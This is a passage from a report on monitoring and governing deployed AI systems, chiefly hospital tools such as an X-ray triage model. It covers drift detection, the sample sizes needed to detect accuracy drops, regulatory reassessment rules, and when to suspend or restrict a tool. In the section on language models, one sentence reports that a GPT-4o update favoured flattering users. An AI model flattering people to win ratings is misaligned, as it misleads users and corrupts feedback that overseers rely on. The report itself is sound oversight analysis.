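| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 84.3% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| One ethnic group (average over groups) | 81.0% to 90.0% | 91% | 99% | 80% | 90% |
| Women | 87.9% | 28% | 78% | 6% | 18% |

The output-based test worked fairly well for patients with other conditions but failed completely for the shift to women. A tumour detector's accuracy ranged from 75.9% to 92.6% on tissue slides from five hospitals, and the classifier test very reliably detected the move to any single hospital.

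These results are a good argument for monitoring inputs. Lower photograph quality reduced accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points, and detecting a drop that small from the model's errors would take about 1,400 images with correct grades. The classifier test needed 100 images and no grades. However, the network first had to learn what lower-quality photographs look like from 31,621 examples in the training data. With 1% of the training data, the detection rate for 100 images fell to 72%, which is still useful.

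The shifts were also extreme. In an experiment with milder shifts, Koch and colleagues made lower-quality photographs five times as likely to enter the recent sample, and the classifier test still detected the change reliably. But these photographs already made up 40% of the collection, so the weighting raised their share to about 77%. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of whether the test would detect a rare group growing from 1% to 3%. A sample of 100 images would typically contain one such case before the change and three after it, too few for any test to detect the change reliably.

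A detected shift can also improve accuracy. The model was slightly more accurate for women than for patients overall, so if a clinic had begun to treat only women and this had set off an alarm, the model's accuracy there would have risen, not fallen.

### When the correct answers change

A pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so no input monitor can detect it. If the hospital adopts a stricter definition of "normal" while its patients and machines stay the same, any statistic calculated from the films will cross its alarm threshold only as often as it would by chance.

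Output monitors fail for the same reason. The same software gives the same outputs for the same mix of films, so the share labeled "normal" stays constant while more of those labels become wrong. Only new correct answers that follow the new definition can reveal the problem, so an audit by radiologists who still used the old definition would miss it.

Output monitors are better at detecting a change in how common a disease is. When the share of abnormal films doubled from 30% to 60% in the first section's example, the share that the tool labelled "normal" fell from 35.3% to 20.6%. The PSI was 0.109, just above an alarm threshold of 0.1. But if the disease stayed as common and the tool began to miss 5% of abnormal films instead of 1%, the share labelled "normal" would rise only from 35.3% to 36.5%. The PSI would be below 0.001, even though the tool would miss five times as many patients with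 disease.

Real changes seldom affect only the relationship between inputs and outcomes, so monitoring inputs or outputs may still give a useful warning. When COVID-19 changed what a fever indicated, daily alerts from the sepsis algorithm in the first section rose by 43%, which a simple count would have revealed.

### The cost of measuring performance

A hospital can avoid these blind spots by checking the tool's answers, but it needs enough checked cases. To detect a fall in accuracy from *p*₀ to *p*₁, the approximate number is

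*n* = [(1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]².

The value 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. For a fall from 95% to 90%, *n* is about 150. This assumes the hospital knows the original 95% exactly. If it also has to estimate that figure from a sample, it needs about 340 cases from each period.

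If a subgroup makes up 1% of films, the hospital needs 15,000 films to collect 150 cases, which takes three years at 5,000 films a year. If it can identify which films belong to the subgroup, it can pay radiologists to label only those 150. Otherwise, radiologists would have to read all 15,000.

Monitoring rare errors takes many checks, even across all patients. Nash and colleagues suggest a random audit of the films that autonomous tools label "normal". About one "normal" label in 118 was wrong in the hospital's original mix, so radiologists would have to reread nearly 1,000 of these films to detect a doubling of the tool's miss rate. A large hospital could manage this, but a small one could need many months.

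Hospitals can reduce the labelling work by choosing films selectively. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests active learning, in which experts label the cases where the model is least certain, because these are often the cases it gets wrong. This method is less likely to catch confident mistakes. If a mobile machine blurs a nodule until it disappears, the tool may classify the film as normal with high confidence, and the film will never reach a radiologist. A hospital should therefore keep some of its labelling budget for randomly chosen films.

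### Late, missing and altered ground truth

Many predictions cannot be checked when they are made because the outcome has not happened yet. Suppose a tool predicts which patients will return to hospital within 90 days, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 90% on 1 January. The first complete outcomes for patients discharged after the drop arrive around 1 April. At ten discharges a day, collecting 150 outcomes takes another 15 days. By then the hospital has acted on about 1,050 predictions from the less accurate tool.

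An earlier outcome can stand in for the final one. Dolin and colleagues give the example of using 30-day readmission instead of 90-day readmission, which would raise the alarm two months earlier in this case. They warn that such substitutes can add noise or become less reliable over time. For instance, if the hospital began phoning every patient in the first month after discharge, early readmissions might fall while later ones did not.

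Whether an outcome is recorded often depends on what the model predicted. If the X-ray tool flags a film, a radiologist checks it the same day, but if it wrongly passes one, the hospital learns of the tumour only if the patient comes back. A monitor that uses only the available outcomes will count most of the false alarms and few of the misses, so it will overestimate the tool's sensitivity.

Acting on the system's advice can also change the outcome it predicted. Suppose the readmission tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would return without help. Nurses visit all 100 and prevent 20 of the readmissions. Only 20 flagged patients are recorded as returning, so the tool's precision appears to have fallen from 40% to 20% because the visits worked. If the hospital retrains the tool on these records, the new version may rate similar patients as low risk, and the nurses will stop visiting them.

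A system's advice can also make its performance look better than it is. If doctors order more tests for patients whom a sepsis alarm flags, they will find more of the sepsis in that group and may never diagnose milder cases in other patients. The alarm will then match the records more closely than it matches patients' actual conditions.

For X-rays, a radiologist can avoid most of this bias by reading a random sample without seeing the tool's answer. Rereading does not help with the readmission tool, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the visits. The hospital could hide the prediction for a small random share of patients and compare outcomes, but those patients might lose help they needed.

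### False alarms and the case for statistical guarantees

Testing many subgroups and metrics for drift produces some false alarms by chance. If a hospital runs 50 independent tests a week, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect two or three false alarms a week, and at least one in 92% of weeks.

The usual correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so each has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The chance of any false alarm in a week is then below 5%, but detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% takes about 340 labelled cases instead of 150. Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that control the expected share of alarms that are false and remain valid when analysts check the results repeatedly. These methods are usually less strict than the standard correction, so they make real changes easier to detect. A hospital might also accept more false alarms for collapsed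 lungs than for minor findings, because missing a change there would do more damage.

Dolin and colleagues argue that much current monitoring is manual, sporadic and reactive. They propose that hospitals treat it as a series of hypothesis tests with stated error rates. One set of tests checks for changes in the data, and another checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ, which clinicians set in advance. If *M*₀ is performance before deployment and *M*₁ is performance now, the second kind of test assumes that *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ and raises an alarm when the data contradict this.

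They also propose testing whether errors have moved from one kind of case to another. Suppose the X-ray tool is 95% accurate on both standing and seated patients, and a fifth of the films are of seated patients. Its accuracy later rises to 97% for standing patients and falls to 87% for seated ones. The average is still 95%, so a test of overall accuracy would miss the change, but a test that compares where the errors occur can detect it, given enough labelled films.

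The main advantage of this approach is that it makes the risk of error explicit. A rule such as "investigate if accuracy looks low" has unknown rates of false alarms and missed declines. With this approach, a hospital can check in advance whether 150 films are enough to detect the fall in accuracy it cares about. Dolin and colleagues also compare their proposal with models that update themselves continually. These models can adapt quickly, but they usually need to be given correct answers frequently, and the constant updates make it harder to establish which version caused an error.

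Dolin and colleagues acknowledge some practical limits. Tests on images and other complex data need larger samples, and tests of performance need ground truth. The tests also assume that cases within each period are independent, so several films of one patient can cause false alarms. The paper's framework excludes generative models, such as language models.

A test that raises no alarm is also hard to interpret. Dolin and colleagues describe their performance test as particularly useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but as they write it, the test starts by assuming that performance is acceptable. A hospital with too few films will usually have no reason to reject that assumption. With 150 labelled films, the test would miss a fall from 95% to 92% about half the time.

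An assurance case needs the reverse test, which assumes that accuracy has fallen to 90% or lower and checks whether the data rule this out. With about 180 labelled films, the test has an 80% chance of passing a tool that is still 95% accurate and a 5% chance of wrongly passing one that is 90% accurate. The extra 30 films are worth labelling because a pass is positive evidence that the tool still works.

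### How much monitoring organisations do

A review of public US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summaries for 692 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 found that 62 of them, or 9.0%, contained a prospective study for surveillance after the device went on sale. A manufacturer could monitor its product without mentioning this in the summary, so the figure measures what companies and the FDA published. Dolin and colleagues cite the review for a broader claim, that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* repeats the broader claim and credits it to Dolin and colleagues.

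Hospitals report far more activity. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of US hospitals. In 2024, 71% used predictive AI within their electronic records. Of these, 79% said they evaluated or monitored it after introducing it, but only 58% did so for all or most of their models. Another 18% answered "don't know", which is worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

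The 79% probably overstates how many hospitals could detect drift, because a single check after installation would count as evaluation. About half of the hospitals did not respond. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to allow for this, but hospitals that monitor their models may still have been more willing to respond. The 79% is consistent with the 9%, which describes what device summaries contain rather than what hospitals do.

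Interviews suggest that the checks are often basic. A chief medical informatics officer quoted in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* recalled that about five years earlier their hospital had monitored nothing, and then began checking once a year. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring AI at all, because many of their projects were still in early validation. Others commonly compared the AI's results with radiologists' reports afterwards, which works only while radiologists still write the reports.

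Reports of accidents are a poor substitute for monitoring. Nash and colleagues expect such reports to be insufficient because users rarely report problems with medical devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's adverse-event database for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and found much of the information missing, vague or inaccurate. The database also omits some of the most important risks, such as training data that poorly represent the patients a model is used on.

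### Monitoring language models

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), covers fields beyond medicine and concentrates on generative AI. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It records which difficulties people raised but cannot show how common each one is.

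Participants lacked reliable ground truth, agreed performance baselines and a dependable way to tell when a model had become outdated. These problems are harder to solve for a language model than for an X-ray tool. A language model's answers vary even without drift, so one changed answer is not evidence of it. Many requests also have no single correct answer. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) notes that reviewers have to judge a text's accuracy, completeness, tone and safety, and that the usual metrics do not fully apply.

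User feedback can catch only some of what drift monitoring misses. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. The GPT-4o update had shown the opposite bias, because users' ratings can favour a model that flatters them. The average rating may therefore reflect who replies or what pleases them.

Reading the conversations themselves gives better evidence, but it raises privacy problems and takes a lot of work. A hospital that wanted to check its booking agent would have to store messages in which patients describe their illnesses. Removing names may not be enough, because times and other details can still identify someone. Long tasks are also slow to review, since a mistake may be in any of dozens of steps.

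### What to do when the alarm goes off

Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure what should happen after an alarm. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Rao and colleagues also report calls for agreed thresholds that would trigger a review or correction.

A drift alert seldom shows what caused the drift. Leest and colleagues describe a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. Page visits by younger customers suddenly drop, and the drift monitor raises an alert. Three different causes could produce the same drift statistic. If a marketing campaign aimed at older customers has changed the mix of visitors for a few days, the shop can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger customers behave, the model may need retraining. If someone has altered the data format, engineers need to repair the data feed, because retraining on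 the corrupted records would make the model worse.

Telling them apart requires information from outside the model, such as a log of software changes, a calendar of campaigns or a record of failed data transfers. Leest and colleagues found that companies often keep this knowledge in chat messages and personal notes, where the engineer who receives the alarm may not find it. For the X-ray tool, a hospital could keep a shared record of new machines, altered exposure settings, changes in referrals and revised definitions. Staff could then link a sudden run of dark films to last week's scanner service within minutes. Radiologists would still have to label enough of those films to find out whether the tool's accuracy had fallen, and the hospital would need a rule for whether to keep using the tool in the meantime.

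## Why systems stay in authorised use after conditions change

An approval usually stays in force until someone withdraws it. If a hospital approves an X-ray tool in January and its mix of patients changes in June, it can keep using the tool without making a new decision. Stopping requires a decision, evidence to justify it and another way of doing the work.

### How use outgrows an approval

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) describes a deployment by six features: the model, its data, the actions it can take, the people who supervise it, the means of controlling it and shutting it down, and the intended use. Approvals often omit some of these. For example, the X-ray tool's approval doesn't limit how long a film can wait for a radiologist or specify who may act on the tool's labels.

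Suppose the hospital then goes through four changes in two years:

- It connects a rehabilitation centre, whose patients often sit for their X-rays.
- It lets junior doctors on night shifts see the tool's labels, and some of them send patients home when the label is "normal".
- Its managers start using the daily count of "normal" labels to decide how many radiologists to book.
- Two radiologists leave, and films labelled "normal" now wait three weeks for a reading instead of a day.

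Only the first change alters the films, so a drift monitor that tracks the films or the tool's outputs could not detect the other three. The night doctors now use the sorting tool to help decide who goes home, although nobody has amended its stated purpose. After the radiologists leave, the tool makes the same errors as before, but a film with a tumour it missed waits nearly three weeks longer to be read.

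Armed forces have similar problems. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), a safety policy for military equipment and digital systems, lists changes in operator training, procedures, surroundings and connected equipment as reasons why use can differ from what was planned. It also calls for close monitoring of urgently bought equipment, because the extra risk that commanders accepted in an emergency can remain when the equipment joins the permanent stock.

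### Whether a change in the world triggers a reassessment

Rules that require a new assessment when a manufacturer changes its product are fairly easy to apply, because the manufacturer knows what it changed and when. No single party makes a gradual change in patients or staffing, so no one has the same knowledge of it. UK defence policy, the EU AI Act and US medical device rules deal with gradual change in different ways.

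UK defence policy addresses changes in the world most directly. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires projects to define the environment in which an AI system has performed acceptably, which corresponds to the operating envelope. To keep the system within that envelope, "the operational environment must be monitored at a contextually appropriate rate". If the context of use changes, the project must re-examine how people control the system and who is accountable for it. A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds "must be taken out of use until reviewed at the appropriate level". These rules would require a military hospital to act if it connected a rehabilitation centre to its X-ray tool, even if the software stayed the same.

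JSP 815 Element 7 adds rules about the safety case, an assurance case about safety. When people plan to use equipment outside its approved safety case, "the risk assessment should be updated to reflect these situations and scenarios". A commanding officer who needs to use equipment this way should hold written permission from the chain of command or the person responsible for operating it safely. The Ministry of Defence also considers it particularly important to check that the safety case's assumptions still hold while the equipment is in service, because they might not if, for example, the user population changes. Periodic reviews should be no more than two years apart.

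Both policies use "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice. Monitoring an AI system's environment is compulsory, but updating the risk assessment for a new use, keeping to the two-year limit and obtaining written permission are only recommended. The cover note to JSP 936 also describes the policy as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development. The policy text therefore shows what the ministry wants but not how often units comply. Element 7 was last revised on 1 September 2026. JSP 936 dates from November 2024 and is due for review at least every two years, so its first review was due by November 2026.

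The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a hospital merger brings in new patients, the system itself has not changed, so the Act relies on monitoring instead. Providers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, and organisations that use it must monitor it too. If an organisation has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. A hospital that has not examined the effects of a merger may have no evidence of such a risk, so the duty to suspend use may not apply.

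Most of these requirements do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays to technical standards and national assessment systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

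The monitoring duties may be an exception to the delay. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* lists provider monitoring and serious incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in regulated products. This is plausible because White & Case describe the delay as covering most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, and the monitoring duties are in Chapter IX. It would be odd, though, for providers to have to monitor compliance with requirements that apply only from 2028. In the meantime, medical device law has its own monitoring duties.

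Existing systems also benefit from a grace period, and Cuatrecasas reports that the Omnibus clarified who qualifies for it. Under the 2024 text, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. A private clinic could therefore double its use of an old tool and treat quite different patients without bringing the tool under the new rules, but redesigning the tool to make it safer might bring it under them.

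The EU's Omnibus also ties an AI system's "safety function" to the purpose its provider has determined, and excludes systems intended only for convenience or efficiency. If a hospital bought a scheduling assistant to save staff time and then came to rely on it to prioritise urgent patients, the provider's classification would not change by itself. The 2024 Act partly covers this case, because anyone who repurposes a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. But someone at the hospital has to recognise that the purpose has changed, which is easy to miss when reliance grows gradually.

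US rules on AI medical devices focus mainly on changes to the product. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes the updates it plans to make, how it will test them and their possible effects. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the plan with the original application. The manufacturer can then make the covered updates without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is final.

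Such a plan makes it easier to respond when conditions change. If the X-ray tool's plan covered retraining on films from new machines, the manufacturer could adapt the tool to the mobile machine fairly quickly. But permission to change the product does not by itself make the hospital or the manufacturer check an unchanged product in new surroundings.

The FDA has recognised this problem but not settled it. *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) acknowledges that changes in patients, clinical practice and infrastructure can degrade a device's performance, and that the retrospective tests and static benchmarks used for many devices are not designed to predict behaviour in changing surroundings. The FDA asked the public to answer, by 1 December 2025, questions that included "What triggers the need for additional assessments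 and more intensive evaluation?" It stated that the document was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

### Why nobody stops the system

A duty to reassess achieves little if nobody has the job of noticing the change. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major organisation in the Ministry of Defence has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer oversees all of the organisation's AI projects, so each tool still needs an owner who would hear about a new site or a shortage of staff. In the X-ray example, the computing department is responsible for the software and the radiologists for the readings, but the board that agreed to the merger may never have heard of the tool. JSP 936 handles formal transfers better, because the officer who receives a system from its developers must understand and accept the risk. But a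 hospital can lose two radiologists without any transfer taking place, so nobody has to accept the extra risk.

If no one has set a threshold for withdrawing a system, people have to argue about whether every new problem is bad enough to justify it. JSP 936's rule on taking a system out of use refers to "acceptable bounds", so it works only if someone has set them. Setting them after a problem has appeared is harder, because by then people know which bounds would let them keep the system.

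Withdrawing a system also causes immediate, visible disruption. If the hospital stops using the X-ray tool on Monday, staff have to sort the films by hand that afternoon, and the manager who ordered the withdrawal will hear their complaints. The patients who benefit will probably never know that the tool would have missed their disease.

Some failures are much easier to act on than others. The US hospital that withdrew its sepsis algorithm early in the COVID-19 pandemic had an unusually clear signal, because alerts rose sharply while sepsis cases fell. The extra alerts were almost certainly wrong, and they took up staff time. If the pandemic had instead made the algorithm miss patients with sepsis, alerts would have fallen, and staff might have seen this as an improvement.

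In a more recent example, more than 100 organisations still had the first version of Epic's sepsis model in use in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study and three years after Epic released a better version. Some may have tested it locally and found it useful, so they were not necessarily wrong to keep it. But published evidence and a better alternative were not enough to make them all switch.

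People can mistake a long run of uneventful use for evidence of safety. Suppose the hospital starts using the X-ray tool on films from a mobile machine without testing it on them. It considers two miss rates equally likely for abnormal films from that machine, 2% and 12%. After the tool has read 60 such films, nobody has complained. If only one miss in 20 leads to a complaint, the chance of no complaints is 94% at the lower miss rate and 70% at the higher one. By Bayes' rule, the lack of complaints reduces the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 43%. At that rate, the tool would already have missed about seven abnormal films.

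### When continuing is the better choice

Critics of suspension can reasonably answer that the alternative to an uncertain tool is seldom perfect. Before the hospital had the X-ray tool, let us say, radiographers sorted the films by urgency and missed 6% of the abnormal ones. If *q* is the probability that the tool now misses 12% of abnormal mobile films rather than 2%, its expected miss rate is

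(1 − *q*) × 2% + *q* × 12% = 2% + 10% × *q*.

The tool's expected miss rate is below the radiographers' 6% only if *q*, the probability that the tool has become twice as bad as they are, is below 40%. At *q* = 30%, the expected rate is 5%, so the hospital should keep using the tool despite that risk. At 50%, the expected rate is 7% and the radiographers are the better choice.

In general, if the tool's miss rate is either *g* (good) or *b* (bad) and the fallback's is *f*, continuing is better when

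*q* < (*f* − *g*) / (*b* − *g*).

The break-even point depends a lot on the fallback. The hospital should stop using the tool once *q* passes 10% if the radiographers miss 3%, but only once it passes 90% if they miss 11%. Hospitals often know the fallback's error rate less well than the tool's, because nobody asked for a validation study before people did the work by hand. The 6% figure may also be out of date, since radiographers who have not sorted films for two years may be slower and less accurate. Relying on that figure to suspend the tool is the same mistake as relying on the tool's old test to keep using it.

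The calculation treats every miss as equally harmful. Hospitals use mobile machines mostly for patients who are too ill to move, and the tool might tend to miss collapsed lungs while the radiographers mainly miss faint nodules. If the tool's average miss did twice as much harm as a radiographer's, the tool would have to miss fewer than 3% of films to be the better choice, and the break-even point would fall from 40% to 10%.

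Suspending a system too readily can also do harm. If every reported change stops the tool for a month, staff will learn not to report small changes, and the hospital will lose its best source of warnings. Outside medicine, Waymo kept its cars in service through the school bus recall. If its crash figures are right, withdrawing them all would probably have caused more injuries than it prevented.

### Restricting use while the evidence comes in

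A hospital can often stop the doubtful use of an AI system and continue its other uses. In JSP 815 Element 7, the Ministry of Defence similarly suggests "imposing operational limitations until the situation can be remedied" when there are shortages of maintenance, training or crew.

The X-ray tool missed 1% of abnormal films in its original test on the fixed machines. The hospital takes 1,500 abnormal films a year, and 150 of them now come from the mobile machine. The table shows the expected number of missed abnormal films per year under each policy.

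| Policy | If the tool misses 2% of abnormal mobile films | If it misses 12% | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool sorts all films | 17 | 32 | 24 |
| Radiographers sort mobile films, tool sorts the rest | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Radiographers sort all films | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Full suspension is by far the worst choice here, because it takes away a tool that works well on 90% of the films. Restriction and full use are nearly equal on average, but restriction avoids the possibility of 32 misses. It also produces evidence, because the tool can label the mobile films without staff seeing the labels, and the radiologists who eventually read every film will supply the correct answers.

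After 100 mobile films, which take about ten weeks, the hospital would have about 30 abnormal ones. Starting from even odds, the probability that the true miss rate is 12% would be:

- 4% if the tool missed none of the 30;
- 21% if it missed one;
- 64% if it missed two.

The break-even point is 40%, so the hospital should lift the restriction after zero or one miss and keep it after two or more. This rule gives the wrong answer about 11% of the time if the true miss rate is 12%, and about 12% of the time if it is 2%. The true rate could also be in between, at 6% or 7%. The tool would then be hard to classify from 30 cases, but a mistake would do little harm because the tool and the radiographers would be about equally good.

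To exclude the affected cases, the hospital needs a reliable way to recognise them. Each film's file records which machine made it, so separating the mobile films is easy. If the problem were films of seated patients and nobody recorded posture, someone would have to look at every film, and the tool would save less time. When the change affects all the cases, as a new definition of "normal" would, the hospital can only restrict what people do with the output. For example, it could stop the night doctors from acting on "normal" labels until a radiologist has read the film.

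Temporary restrictions also need an end date and an owner. Otherwise the radiographers may still be sorting mobile films by hand two years later, long after there is enough evidence to let the tool handle them, or someone may quietly lift the restriction because the department is busy.

### An approval that lists its assumptions

Many of these problems are easier to handle if the original approval lists its assumptions and what will happen if they stop being true. The next table shows such a list for the X-ray tool. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real hospital would set them based on its own case numbers and the harm each failure could cause.

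| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All films come from the two fixed machines | Machine identifier in each film's file | Any film from another machine | Imaging systems manager | Sort those films by hand and test the tool on them silently |
| Few patients sit for their X-rays | Share of seated films, which radiographers record | Over 10% in four weeks | Lead radiographer | Sort seated films by hand until radiologists have checked a sample |
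| "Normal" keeps its definition | Log of changes to reporting policy | Any planned change | Clinical lead for radiology | Relabel a set of test films and score the tool again before the change |
| The software is version 2 | Version number, read each morning | Any other number | Computing manager | Restore version 2 or sort by hand until the new version passes its tests |
| The tool misses about 1% of abnormal films and never more than 2% | Abnormal films that the tool labelled "normal", from radiologists' final reports | Five or more in a month | Named consultant radiologist | Look for a common cause within two days and restrict or suspend use |
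| A radiologist reads every film within two days, before anyone acts on a "normal" label | Longest wait, and discharges before a reading | Any wait over five days, or any early discharge | Head of radiology | Hide the labels from other staff and read the waiting films first |

The hospital should set each numerical threshold by calculating how often it would give a false alarm or fail to detect a real problem. With about 125 abnormal films a month, a threshold of five misses would give a false alarm in about one month in 100 if the tool still missed 1% of them. If the miss rate rose to 5%, the tool would reach that threshold in the first month about three times out of four. A threshold of two misses would detect the rise sooner, but it would give false alarms in more than a third of months.

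Three of the six rows need no statistics. Someone at the hospital decides on a new machine, definition or software version, or can see it in a file, so the owner can act before the tool has misread enough films to change an average. In the last row, the tool is as accurate as before but its errors do more harm, which no test of the tool could reveal.

The table would cover only assumptions that someone thought to write down. Nobody approving the tool would have listed "managers will not use the labels to book radiologists". Maintaining the table also takes staff time, which a hospital with dozens of AI tools could not spare for all of them. The Ministry of Defence recommends matching the effort to the risk and accepts that a simple risk assessment may be more suitable than a safety case for some equipment.

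### Approvals that expire and assurance cases that update

An expiry date deals with some of the unlisted assumptions, because it forces a review even when nobody has noticed a change. It also reverses the default, so the approval lapses unless the hospital decides to continue.

UK defence policy already sets expiry dates for some exceptions. JSP 815 Element 7 requires any exemption from health and safety law to last for a defined period and be reviewed before that period ends. The paragraph on written permission to use equipment outside its safety case sets no such limit, although this permission is at similar risk of becoming routine.

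Saparning proposes a much broader scheme, in which an AI system could operate only with a digitally signed certificate for a particular use and jurisdiction. An assessor would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. Every score would have to reach a set threshold, and in safety-critical uses the lower end of each score's confidence interval would have to reach it too. The certificate would state the conditions of use and an expiry date. An authority could suspend or revoke it after a serious incident, a change in the law or drift in the model, and hospitals and insurers could check its status automatically.

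Requiring the confidence interval to clear the threshold is a good idea, because a system with little evidence would then fail even if its results so far looked good. But as written, the formula would let more dangerous systems pass more easily. Saparning defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, and the third-party score as the size of the effects, so more dangerous systems would score higher. He presumably intends a high score to mean low risk, but a standard that machines enforce cannot leave this to interpretation. Revocation for drift would also depend on someone detecting the drift. Saparning's argument rests largely on comparisons with aircraft, medicines and finance, which make the idea plausible but do not show that it would work for AI.

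The length of the approval determines how long an unnoticed change can last. If a harmful change is equally likely to happen at any time, it will continue for an average of half the review interval before the next review, so a two-year interval gives an average exposure of one year. Reviews every six months would reduce this to three months but would require four times as many reviews. If the same staff had to do them all, each review might be too brief to find anything. An expiry date is therefore a poor substitute for the event-based checks in the table, which could detect a new machine on its first day.

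Continuously updated assurance cases, such as DNV's AssuranceOps proposal, are meant to cover the time between reviews. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) describes how this can work. Monitoring software checks incoming data and records the results. Engineers turn legal and safety requirements into rules that a program can apply, and the program checks the monitoring results and system settings against these rules before releasing an update. The program blocks the update if it misses a safety threshold or its origin cannot be verified. Auditors can also use the results as evidence.

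These checks work better for changes in the product than for changes in the world, because a rule that runs only before an update will not run for two years if the hospital keeps the same version that long. To cover that case, the software would have to apply the rules on a schedule and be able to restrict or stop a system already in use.

Automatic updating can also make an outdated case look current. The software could update the X-ray tool's miss rate every night and put that day's date beside it, while the sentence saying that radiologists read every film within two days remained unchanged since January. Each claim needs either data that could show it is false or a person who checks it by a set date. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a more modest version in the UK Defence AI Centre's handbook, which treats assurance as a cycle and recommends that staff keep short, up-to-date documents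 about each model and the system around it.

There is little evidence on whether continuous assurance reduces harm. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that many proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions or over long periods. The mechanisms in these studies rarely connected monitoring results with the people responsible and the evidence for compliance. The two reviewers often disagreed at first about which studies to include (their agreement score was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so another team might have selected a somewhat different set.

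A useful trial would compare hospitals that use expiring approvals or updated assurance cases with similar hospitals that don't. It could measure how long each hospital takes to notice a real change, such as a new scanner or a merger, and how many patients the tool misreads in the meantime. It should also count unnecessary suspensions and measure how well the fallback works during them, because a scheme that quickly stops faulty tools could still harm patients if it often stops good ones too.
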